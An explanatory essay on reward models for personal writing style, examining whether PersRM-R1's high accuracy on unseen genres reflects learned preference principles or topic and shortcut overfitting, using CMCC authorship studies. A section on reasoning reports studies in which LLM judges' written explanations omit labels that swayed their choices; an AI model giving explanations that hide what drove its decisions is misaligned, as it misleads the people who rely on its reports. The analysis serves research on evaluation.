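# Does reward-model accuracy on unseen genres show learned preference principles or topic overfitting?

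## Reward models, genres and topics

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a text, usually a language model's response to a prompt, to estimate how much people, or one particular person, would like it. Developers train reward models because a good response is easier to recognise than to define. They collect many human choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores where asking a person each time would take too long. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model scores a language model's responses and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses.

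This works only if the scores still match people's preferences for texts unlike those in the training data. Researchers often check this by testing the model on a genre left out of training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, took high accuracy on unseen genres as a sign that their model had learned principles of personal preference rather than merely overfitting to its training topics. Whether that follows depends on what the model learns in training and how the test texts differ from the training texts.

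### How a reward model learns from pairs

A typical training example has three parts: a prompt $x$, the response $y_c$ that a person chose, and the response $y_r$ that the person rejected. To turn such pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule from there. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ be any number, positive or negative, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

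$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to making the average of this loss over all pairs as small as possible:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

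Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training has the strongest effect on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

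Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have given the same result as 1.5 and 0.5, because the formula uses only the gap between them. Any amount that the model adds to a score because of the prompt alone appears in both scores and cancels. Subject matter can therefore affect the result only through a difference between the two responses, for instance when one stays on the prompt's subject and the other wanders off it.

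The loss also contains no term for the reason behind a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference label carries at most one bit of information, and gives the example of a user who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison in the training data shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user always prefers the large red one. "Prefer the larger box" and "prefer the red box" both fit this data perfectly. A thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not show which rule the user follows, but a single comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would.

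### Scalar, generative and personal reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number for each response, so it compares two responses by scoring each separately. Developers usually make one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a score. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text. *GRAM* (2025) compares the two designs. Scalar models learn by the pairwise loss above, while generative models receive the prompt with both responses and predict a label for the better one. Some generative models write a score for each response instead. A reasoning reward model is trained to reason in writing before it scores.

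A general reward model has no information about who is asking. A personal reward model needs that information and can get it from an exemplar, a sample of the person's own writing included in the input with the prompt. The model scores a response based on the prompt and the exemplar, and a high score should mean that the response suits the person who wrote the exemplar. In Li and colleagues' set-up, a generative model receives the exemplar and two candidate responses, lists criteria such as tone and personal style, compares the candidates on each criterion and then scores both.

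An exemplar lets a model make personal judgements from a single page of someone's writing, but it also introduces a new source of error. The page has a subject, a length and a format as well as the person's habits of phrasing, and a response can resemble it in any of these. Instructions to a generative model can name style as the criterion, but the label on a training pair still records only which response was right.

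### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually report how often the model ranks a test pair correctly. Let $N$ be the number of test pairs, $W$ the number in which the preferred response gets the strictly higher score, and $T$ the number of ties. The definition that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give comes to

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}.$$

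If a tie counts as half correct, a model that ranks 150 of 200 pairs correctly and ties on 10 has an accuracy of 77.5%. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives scalar models no credit for ties, which would lower that accuracy to 75%. The choice matters little for scalar models, whose scores rarely tie, but more for generative models that give whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Generative models can also favour whichever response comes first, so Ma and colleagues shuffle the order.

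Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on pairs and less on tests with more candidates, such as 25% on *RewardBench 2* (2025), where the model must find the one correct response among four. Accuracy depends only on which response scores highest, so a gap of 0.01 between two scores counts as much as a gap of 3, and it doesn't matter which feature of the text produced the ranking. Two models that follow quite different rules will therefore have identical accuracy on any test set where those rules pick the same responses.

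### What a test can withhold

The weakest test withholds only individual preference pairs. The researcher shuffles the data, trains the model on most of it and tests on the rest. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of how researchers test language systems on new data, describe this random split as the field's usual practice for decades. It detects a model that has memorised individual examples. But every regularity in the dataset, accidental or not, is as strong in the test part as in the training part, so a model that has learned an accidental one, such as a preference for red boxes, still passes.

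An author-disjoint split is stricter because no writer appears in both the training and test sets. The model therefore has to rely on the exemplar and cannot use what it learned about a particular writer. The new writers may still cover the same topics, especially if an experimenter assigned the topics.

Researchers can withhold topics from training, but doing so is difficult. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024), a study of systems that decide whether two texts have the same author, warns of topic leakage, which can happen when researchers assume that categories with different names have different content. For example, training on "housing" and testing on "local politics" withholds little if both categories contain many arguments about rent.

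A test on an unseen genre uses a kind of text, such as blog posts, that was left out of the preference data used to train and tune the reward model. The underlying language model was very likely trained on blog posts earlier, during pretraining on large amounts of general text, so the genre is seldom new to the system as a whole.

The broadest test is to train a reward model on one dataset and test it on another. This changes the writers, judges, topics, genres and how the rejected responses were produced, all at once. A model that passes has remained accurate despite these changes, but when a model fails, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

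Many papers describe these tests using the word "domain". Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can Humans Identify Domains?* that the word is loosely defined and can refer to genre, topic, medium or style. The phrase "accuracy on unseen domains" therefore doesn't specify which of these was new.

### A new genre with an old topic

Barrett and colleagues distinguish genre, the communicative purpose of a text, from topic, its subject matter. In *Separating Style from Substance*, Fincke and Boschee (2024) give baseball and politics as examples of different topics, and a blog post and an academic article as examples of different genres. A single document has both a genre and a topic. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) gives the example of a customer's comments on a jazz album, which are a review by genre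 and entertainment by topic, and notes that other reviews deal with science or history.

A woman might write about a new law that caps rent increases, once in an email to her brother and once in a blog post. The email greets him by name, asks about his lease and ends with a joke. The blog post has a headline, explains the law to strangers and links to its text. The genres differ, but both texts are full of "rent", "landlord", "tenant" and "cap". Both also show her habits, such as asking questions that she answers herself and never using exclamation marks.

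Suppose a reward model has been trained on emails but never on blog posts. In the test, it receives a writer's email about the rent law as the exemplar and must choose which of two blog posts suits her better, her own about the rent law or a stranger's about cycle lanes. A model that only counts shared subject words will choose correctly in a genre absent from its preference training, without having learned any of her writing habits. If the stranger's post is also about the rent law, shared subject words are no longer enough to identify hers.

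Researchers have built text collections with exactly this overlap. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, describes CMCC, for which 21 students each wrote on the same six topics in each of six genres. Withholding a genre from such a collection, and nothing else, leaves all six topics in the training data.

### Three explanations of a high score

One explanation for accuracy on unseen genres is that the model has learned a preference principle, a rule based on the reason for the preference, so it still decides correctly when topic, genre and wording change. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes this requirement in causal terms. Some properties of a response determine its true value, and a robust reward should stay the same when only the other properties change. Which properties matter depends on the task. The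 paper counts stylistic bias as irrelevant, which is reasonable for a model of general quality, but style is the reason for the preference when a model is meant to recognise what suits one writer.

Another explanation is topic overfitting, in which the model relies on subject matter that predicts the label in the training data but is not the reason for the preference. The model may have learned that responses about particular subjects tend to win, or it may have learned to favour whichever response shares the exemplar's subject. The matching rule is more troublesome because it also works on subjects absent from the training data.

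The remaining possibility is that the reward model relies on a shortcut other than topic, such as length or machine-written style. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label without being the reason for the preference. If people wrote the preferred responses in a dataset and a language model wrote most of the rejected ones, a reward model that penalizes machine-written prose will predict the labels well for emails, essays and blog posts alike.

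*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show why a high score may not decide between such explanations. A network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are larger and always sit in the top right or bottom left corner, while the moons sit in the other two. Shape, size and position all give the right answer, so testing on pictures made the same way cannot show which rule the network learned. If the test pictures have random sizes, the size rule fails but the position rule still works. A changed test exposes only shortcuts that rely on the cues it changes, and a new genre does not necessarily change the topic cue or the machine-style cue.

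Some invented figures make this concrete. Say the preferred response shares the exemplar's subject in 90% of training pairs, the rejected response shares it in the other 10%, and a model follows the matching rule and nothing else. Its accuracy is 90%. On a new genre whose pairs the researcher built in the same way, it is still 90%. If both responses always share the exemplar's subject, accuracy falls to 50%, and if only the rejected response ever shares it, to zero. The explanations thus come apart, but under changes other than a change of genre:

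| Change in the test | Preference principle | Topic overfitting | Length or machine style |
|---|---|---|---|
| New genre, same topics, pairs built as before | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |
| New topics, preferred response still on the exemplar's topic | Stays high | Falls if the model learned particular topics; stays high if it learned to match them | Stays high |
| Both responses on the exemplar's topic | Stays high | Falls to about 50% | Stays high |
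| Responses reworded to remove differences in length and machine style, with the writer's habits kept | Stays high | Stays high | Falls to about 50% |

The entries describe models that rely on a single cue. A real model may combine several, so removing one would lower its accuracy, but not to chance. Rewording needs particular care with personal writing, because a model that had learned the right principle should respond to the writer's habits and would also fail if the paraphrase removed them.

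A low score on an unseen genre is also ambiguous. Hupkes and colleagues describe how researchers who ask whether a model has learned a task in the intended way take failure on changed data as proof that it has not. This inference is weaker for preferences, because what a person wants can vary with the genre. For example, someone may like terse emails and leisurely essays. A model that had correctly learned the taste for terseness from the emails would then choose wrongly among the essays, even if it had not overfit to topic.

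## A personal reward model tested on blogs, interviews and chats

In August 2025, Li and colleagues published PersRM-R1, a reasoning reward model for personal writing style. The main version has 7 billion parameters and started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba. A smaller version has 3 billion parameters.

### The writers and the split

The texts come from CCAT, which contains Reuters news stories by 50 authors, and CMCC, the collection of student writing. Li and colleagues trained the reward model on the news stories and the students' emails and essays, and kept the blogs, interviews and chats for a separate test. The two responses in each pair differ in how closely they match the exemplar's author. People wrote some of the responses, and a language model generated others.

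| Part of the data | CCAT authors | CMCC authors | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 45 | 18 | about 17,200 |
| Validation | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Test on the training genres | 3 | 2 | 334 |
| Test on unseen genres | 0 | 3 | 439 |

No author in the training pairs appears in either test. But CMCC has only 21 authors, and 18 of them are in training, so the unseen-genre test uses the remaining three: the validation author and the two students from the test on emails and essays. Developers use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so the validation author had some indirect influence on the finished model. That influence was probably slight, because the validation set had only 200 pairs and also included two news authors. Because the two students appear in both CMCC tests, a change of writers accounts for less of any difference between the results than it would with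 three new people.

### Two stages of training

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate. Li and colleagues gave a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an exemplar and two responses, and asked it for a list of criteria, a step-by-step comparison and two whole-number scores. Their prompt suggested four criteria: adherence to personal style, consistency of tone and voice, fluency and coherence, and relevance to the person's preferences and experiences. It also allowed the large model to add others. PersRM-R1 then made one pass through the resulting texts and learned to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

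$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

so the model improves by making the large model's written judgements more probable, reasoning and scores alike.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own judgements and a rule rewards them by outcome. A judgement earns the better reward if its final scores put the preferred response ahead. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples eight judgements of the same pair and compares them with one another. If judgement $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

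$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the eight and $s$ their standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a judgement more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose six of the eight judgements rank the pair correctly, and a correct ranking earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct judgement gets an advantage of roughly 0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73. When all eight are correct, none beats the average, and the pair teaches the model next to nothing. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself.

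The rule grades the scores and not the reasoning that comes before them.

### Accuracy and the case for the claim

PersRM-R1-7B correctly ranked 93.8% of the CCAT pairs, 94.6% of the CMCC pairs from emails and essays, and 92.3% of the pairs from blogs, interviews and chats. The 3-billion-parameter version reached 91.8%, 92.2% and 89.7%. Li and colleagues cite the results on the unseen genres as evidence that the model learned "underlying principles of personal preference".

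The gains from training support this conclusion more strongly than the 92.3% accuracy alone. Before training, the base model scored 75.8% on the emails and essays and 72.4% on the unseen genres. Training added 18.8 points in the genres it covered and 19.9 points in the unseen ones. If PersRM-R1 had mainly learned how emails open or how essays build paragraphs, the gain should have shrunk in chats, where people write in fragments and answer one another, but it did not. Memory of individual writers cannot explain the gain either, since the training pairs contain none of these three students. The result also comes within 1.4 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general language model with ten times as many parameters.

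### How large a drop is 2.3 points?

PersRM-R1-7B's accuracy fell 2.3 points from the students' emails and essays to the unseen genres. Part of the drop could come from overfitting to the training genres, and part from the unseen genres, which may be harder to judge. Li and colleagues' baselines help separate these possibilities. None of them trained on the PersRM-R1 pairs, so the split between training genres and unseen genres doesn't apply to them. A change in their accuracy reflects the difficulty of the texts, what the models had learned earlier, and chance.

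The most useful baselines are the base model and two general-purpose reasoning reward models of the same size, RM-R1-7B and RRM-7B, which other groups published in May 2025. The table compares them with PersRM-R1 and two partial versions that Li and colleagues trained, each without one of the two stages.

| Model | Trained on these pairs | CCAT | CMCC, emails and essays | Unseen genres | Change from CMCC |
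|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | No | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 | −3.4 |
| RRM-7B | No | 87.2 | 89.6 | 89.3 | −0.3 |
| RM-R1-7B | No | 89.8 | 88.2 | 89.7 | +1.5 |
| Supervised stage only, 7B | Yes | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 | −5.5 |
| Reinforcement stage only, 7B | Yes | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 | −4.0 |
| PersRM-R1-3B | Yes | 91.8 | 92.2 | 89.7 | −2.5 |
| PersRM-R1-7B | Yes | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 | −2.3 |

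Li and colleagues tested eight outside models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their changes ranged from a loss of 5.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a gain of 1.5 for RM-R1-7B, and averaged a loss of 2.4. PersRM-R1-7B's loss is therefore about what one would expect from a model with no training genres to fit. On its own, that loss gives no reason to suspect that PersRM-R1-7B overfit to emails and essays.

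PersRM-R1-7B's lead over the other reasoning models is smaller on the unseen genres. It beats RM-R1-7B by 6.4 points on emails and essays but by 2.6 points on the unseen genres, or about 11 pairs out of 439. Its lead over RRM-7B falls from 5.0 points to 3.0. Some of what PersRM-R1 gained from personal training therefore seems specific to the genres in that training, unless RM-R1 and RRM happen to be unusually good at blogs and chats. The eight outside models can't settle this, because their results differ so much on how hard the new genres are.

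Whether PersRM-R1-7B generalises better than its base model also depends on how the drop in accuracy is measured. PersRM-R1-7B lost fewer percentage points on the unseen genres, but its error rate rose by a larger proportion. It got 5.4% of the email and essay pairs wrong and 7.7% of the unseen-genre pairs, an increase of 43%, compared with 14% for the base model. A model with 94.6% accuracy makes so few errors that even a modest fall in points can be a large relative increase in errors. Neither measure is the correct one, so any claim that one model generalises better than the other is weak.

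The partially trained versions also lost accuracy. After the supervised stage alone, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 82.2%, 2.1 points more than the base model lost, as one would expect if imitating written judgements about emails and essays carried over only in part. With reinforcement alone, it fell from 84.2% to 80.2%, slightly more than the base model's drop. The full sequence had the smallest fall of the three, and Li and colleagues credit reinforcement with letting the model generalise beyond what it copied. The figures are consistent with that interpretation, but the smaller fall could also reflect a ceiling effect, since any method that brings accuracy close to the maximum leaves less room for a drop in points. The error rates of the supervised and full versions rose by similar proportions, 45% and 43%.

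### What the level of accuracy adds

Li and colleagues draw a conclusion about overfitting to topic, but these comparisons all test overfitting to genre. CMCC has the same topics in every genre, so a small drop in accuracy on an unseen genre is as consistent with topic matching as with a learned principle.

RM-R1-7B ranked 89.7% of the unseen-genre pairs correctly without training on any pairs from these collections. Li and colleagues report that existing reasoning reward models, of which it is one, were trained mostly on mathematics and common-sense reasoning. It may have a good general ability to compare styles, or the pairs may contain cues that any capable reader would pick up. Either way, the 42 points between PersRM-R1's 92.3% and the 50% expected from guessing cannot all be attributed to learned preference. Training on personal preferences can explain PersRM-R1's improvement over its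 own base model, but a model without that training scored nearly as well.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the model three exemplars instead of one. More writing should make a person's habits easier to recognise. On the unseen genres, the base model gained 3.8 points, while PersRM-R1-7B rose from 92.3% to 92.6%, roughly one more correct pair. Training may have already taught PersRM-R1-7B to extract what it needed from one exemplar. But a model that relied on the exemplar's subject would also need only one, so the small gain doesn't favour either explanation.

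No independent group appears to have repeated the unseen-genre test, and later work on personal reward models has used other data. In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, RM-R1-7B scored 65.1% on questions about art and entertainment, 69.4% on lifestyle and 67.7% on society, well below its 89.7% on Li and colleagues' pairs. Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. Ma and colleagues normally withhold the user's profile from the models, and their preferred responses satisfy a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover, whereas Li and colleagues' pairs depend on resemblance to a writer. The rejected responses in Ma and colleagues' benchmark are also good answers in general. Human raters gave them between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and only about 1.5 for meeting the user's personal criteria, so a model that succeeds by recognising generally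 better prose would have little basis for choosing between the responses.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer personal reward model and starts from the premise that existing ones struggle with new users who have given little feedback. Li and colleagues designed PersRM-R1 for this situation, so the two groups at least disagree about how far the problem is solved.

### Reasoning about personal narrative

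Li and colleagues base their second argument on the text that PersRM-R1 writes before it scores. They found that after reinforcement learning, the model checked its earlier steps, backtracked, set subgoals and worked back from a conclusion. Of these behaviors, only setting subgoals appeared after the supervised stage alone. They also found criteria that the supervised data did not explicitly contain.

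Their main example is about whether gender discrimination is still an issue in the United States. The exemplar built its whole argument around an anecdote about working as a male secretary. The version with only supervised training applied its standard criteria. The full model added another, "Argumentation Grounded in Personal Narrative", gave it decisive weight and chose the response that was similarly built around a story. In a longer sample of its output, the response with this structure scored 9 and the other 7, although both did reasonably well on tone and fluency.

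If this criterion determined the scores, it would be good evidence that the model had learned a preference principle. Someone who argues from personal experience may well do so on any subject, and in a blog as much as in an essay, so the habit would be a more useful criterion than the word "secretary".

The training gives some reason for caution about the added criteria. The prompt that produced the supervised examples invited the large model to add criteria, so PersRM-R1 learned to do the same from the start. Reinforcement then gives every token of a judgement the same advantage, so a remark about personal narrative becomes more likely whenever it comes before a correct ranking, even if the ranking would have been the same without it. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a fault when a model judges by assumptions beyond the criteria supplied. An extra criterion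 is a discovery rather than an embellishment only if it improves the decision, and examples of successful judgements cannot show whether it does.

When language models act as judges, their written explanations can omit what influenced their choices. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave six models pairs of responses with invented labels, such as the dates 1950 and 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the responses. On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude-3-Haiku chose the first response by 71 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned them. GPT-4o shifted by 16 points, also without mentioning the dates. Qwen3-235B shifted by about 30 points on both factual answers and creative writing, but it mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations for factual answers and only 5% for creative writing. *The Silent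 Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used source and date labels, also found that explanations often omitted labels that had influenced the decision.

These judges wrote a brief justification and were not trained as reasoning reward models, so their percentages do not apply to PersRM-R1. But PersRM-R1 could likewise choose a response because it repeats the exemplar's subject, then fluently justify the choice in terms of voice and narrative.

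Asking for criteria first may not prevent this. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested judges on pairs of summaries whose labels were hidden, revealed, reversed or replaced with an uninformative badge. They found that rankings and explanations shifted substantially with the labels. In one of their remedies, the judge reasoned through set criteria before deciding, much as PersRM-R1 does. A stricter procedure, in which the judge first wrote notes with quotations from the source, could not edit them afterwards, and had to score from those notes alone, worked markedly better than the baselines. PersRM-R1 also writes its criteria, analysis and scores in that order, but nothing requires it to base the scores on the analysis.

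The closest parallel to its training is in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, where Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained generative reward models with GRPO and, in one condition, rewarded only the correct choice. To check the reasoning, they broke human judges' explanations into points and measured what share of them the model also made, matching each of the model's points to at most one human point. In one comparison of two advertisements, the human made four criticisms of one or the other, including a missing product name and a breach of the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right advertisement, but o3 made three of the four criticisms, while o3-mini made none of them and praised the emojis.

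Training on the outcome alone lowered this agreement from 0.25 to 0.21 on general tasks and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded reasons that matched people's, agreement on general tasks rose to 0.37, while outcome rewards during training were nearly the same with or without this addition. So a model can learn to choose better while its stated reasons become worse by human standards. Agreement with people does not show what caused a model's choice. The model may decide on a sound basis that the annotators overlooked, or give the annotators' reasons but decide on a different basis.

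Showing that a written reasoning step caused an answer requires an intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes that a statement in the reasoning is irrelevant to the answer if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a test of this kind. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Written steps therefore constrain the answer in some settings, chiefly on tasks that are difficult for the model.

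Li and colleagues' interpretation is therefore still possible, since recognising a stranger's style from one page may be hard enough for the reasoning to matter. But PersRM-R1 ranks more than 90% of pairs correctly, and Jia and Mu found that the link between reasoning steps and answers was weakest on the tasks with the highest accuracy. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason with reinforcement learning was less likely to follow a corrupted step. None of their tasks involved judging style, so any estimate of how much PersRM-R1 relies on its reasoning would be a guess.

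*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes between information that is present in a model, information that can influence its decision, and information it actually used. The distinction also applies to the secretary example, although the paper covers judges' internal activity and not their written reasoning. On a benchmark where the superficially better answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier that read the same judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The judges thus contained information about the better answer that their decisions did not reflect. PersRM-R1's remark about personal narrative shows that the model can describe the habit. Testing whether the habit affected the scores would require reversing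 that remark partway through the reasoning, or rewriting the response without its story, and checking whether the 9 and the 7 change.

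## Studies that separate topic from genre

The blogs, interviews and chats in the unseen-genre test come from CMCC. Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin (2009), in *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples*, asked 21 undergraduates the same six questions in each of six genres: email, essay, blog, chat, interview and group discussion. This produced 36 texts per student, 756 in total, with the interviews and discussions transcribed from speech. The questions were about the Catholic Church, gay marriage, the Iraq war, the legalisation of marijuana, privacy rights and gender discrimination. Li and colleagues' secretary example uses the gender discrimination question. The emails and essays in their training data already covered all six questions, so the unseen-genre test cannot by itself rule out reliance on topic.

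### Five topic words

An experiment by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to identify which of the 21 students had produced a text. The first version used 88 measures of word use, such as the percentage of emotion words, and the frequencies of 64 common words. A second version also used the frequencies of five topic words ("catholic", "church", "marijuana", "marriage" and "school").

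When the researchers trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, average accuracy was 75% without the topic words and 76% with them. The words mattered more when the researchers tested on email after training on only four other genres. Adding them raised accuracy from 57% to 90% when essays were the missing genre, from 57% to 81% without interviews, from 67% to 95% without blogs and from 76% to 100% without discussions. Accuracy fell only when chats were missing, from 71% to 52%, or from 15 students to 11.

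The result was very different when they withheld one question and trained on the other five:

| Withheld question | Accuracy without topic words (%) | Accuracy with topic words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | 81 | 76 |
| Gay marriage | 95 | 71 |
| Iraq war | 86 | 86 |
| Marijuana | 95 | 29 |
| Privacy rights | 100 | 62 |
| Gender discrimination | 67 | 67 |
| Average | 87 | 65 |

Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues traced the drops in accuracy to words that are rare in training and common in the test. Hardly anyone uses "marijuana" when answering the other five questions. If one student does, the classifier learns to associate the word with that student. Everyone uses the word in the test, so the classifier attributes many texts to that student. Removing "marijuana" from the topic words raised accuracy on the marijuana question from 29% to 90%, and removing "school" raised accuracy on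 privacy rights from 62% to 100%.

The classifier with topic words did slightly better than the other version on new genres but much worse on new topics. Testing only on new genres would not have revealed the problem.

The parallel with reward models is imperfect because each test document in the genre experiment combined everything a student had produced in that genre, on all six questions. The topic words could therefore only reflect a student's habits, such as saying "marijuana" where someone else says "pot". In a test on single texts, the same words would also identify the subject.

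A new genre is still a hard test in other ways. With a list of 659 very common words in place of the 64, accuracy was 94% on a withheld question but only 82% on a withheld genre. People use even ordinary words differently in chat than in essays, so accuracy on unseen genres is good evidence that a model can handle such differences.

### Identifying one student among 21

Transfer between writing and speech was especially weak. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues trained classifiers to identify 21 students in one genre, then tested the classifiers on another. Average accuracy was 36% between two written genres and 17% between the two spoken ones. It was 9% from speech to writing and 6% from writing to speech. Guessing would give 4.8%. A classifier trained only on essays identified 67% of the students in blogs, but only 5% in both chats and interviews. One trained only on emails identified 43%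 in blogs, 10% in chats and 0% in interviews.

Set beside 5% or 10%, PersRM-R1's 92.3% on the unseen genres looks like an enormous advance, but the two tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much. A pairwise test offers one wrong answer and the identification test offers 20. Suppose a system prefers the right student to any given rival with probability $p$, and that the 20 comparisons are independent. The probability that the right student comes first is then

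$$p^{20}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.923^{20} \approx 0.20.$$

If the comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 92.3% would correspond to only 20% in the 21-way task, and the 75% that the 2009 classifier averaged on withheld genres would require about 98.6% against each rival. Real comparisons are not independent, because an atypical text tends to be misclassified against many rivals at once, so the true 21-way accuracy is higher than the formula gives. The calculation shows only how much the two scales differ.

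AuthBench, a 2026 benchmark that Wang describes, covers 153,825 authors, ten languages and 66 genres. When judging whether two texts share an author, the best model has an error rate of 7.6% at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. When searching for a text's author, the best model places the right one among its first five candidates only 25.8% of the time.

The training also differs. The 2009 classifier was trained on writing by the same 21 students it later had to identify, whereas PersRM-R1 was trained on no writing by its three test students and relied on an exemplar instead.

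### Writers who are new to the model

That last difference is also the best argument in Li and colleagues' favour. The marijuana result depended on a learned link between a word and a particular student, and PersRM-R1 cannot have learned such a link for new writers. Topic can help the model only when the preferred response shares the subject of the exemplar or the question and the rejected response does not.

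Whether this happens depends on how the researchers built each pair. Some preferred responses are the same writer's answers to different questions, and others are copies of the writer's text in which a language model replaced up to six words with synonyms. The rejected responses come from other writers or from a language model.

Take first a pair in which the preferred response answers a different question. The exemplar is a student's blog post about marijuana, the preferred response is her post about Iraq, and the rejected response is another student's post. A model that only matches subjects has nothing to gain here. If the other student also wrote about marijuana, it chooses wrongly every time. If the other student's question is a random one of the six, it chooses wrongly in the one case in six where that question is marijuana and has to guess in the other five, so its accuracy is

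$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 42\%.$$

Matching the prompt's question would be no better, because a response written for a different question looks off-topic beside one that answers the question asked.

Now suppose that the preferred response is a near-copy of the exemplar. It is certain to be about marijuana, so the same model chooses correctly whenever the other student wrote about something else and guesses when both wrote about marijuana:

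$$\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{12} \approx 92\%.$$

This is almost exactly PersRM-R1's score, but the match is a coincidence that depends on the assumptions. If half the pairs were of each type, topic matching would give 67%. Topic matching could account for the whole score only if near-copies made up nearly all of the pairs, or if the rejected responses differed from the exemplar's subject much more often than expected by chance. Li and colleagues do not report the proportions of each type. Topic matching alone therefore probably does not explain the 92.3%, although it could have contributed a good part of it.

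PersRM-R1 could have learned topic matching from its training data, because 45 of its 63 training authors were Reuters journalists. Wang describes a 2026 experiment by Malik and Awan on Reuters C50, which appears to be the same collection of news stories. When a language model heavily rewrote the texts, an authorship system's accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points on blogs but did not change significantly on the Reuters stories. Malik and Awan attribute this to each journalist covering a fixed beat, so the subject still identifies the writer after the style is gone. In training pairs built from such stories, the response that shares the exemplar's subject will often be the right one.

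If PersRM-R1 mainly matched topics, it should do better on journalists with fixed beats than on students who all answered the same questions. But it ranked 93.8% of the journalists' pairs correctly and 94.6% of the pairs from students' emails and essays. This is only modest evidence against topic matching as its main method, because the two sets also differ in formality and length, and the tests involved three journalists and two students.

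### Tests in which topic misleads

Authorship researchers have worked on the same problem for years, and some of their experiments measure the influence of topic directly. In *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution*, Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues (2014) used the CMCC texts but kept the genre fixed and varied only the question. They trained classifiers on texts about the test question, one other question, or all five others.

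A classifier that used content words identified 26.6% of essay authors when it trained on essays about the same question. Its accuracy fell to 5.9%, close to chance, when it trained on one other question, and recovered only to 12.6% with five. A classifier that used three-character sequences, which capture word endings and punctuation as well as subject matter, fell from 30.9% to 13.3% with one other question but rose to 36.7% with five, higher than when it trained on the same question.

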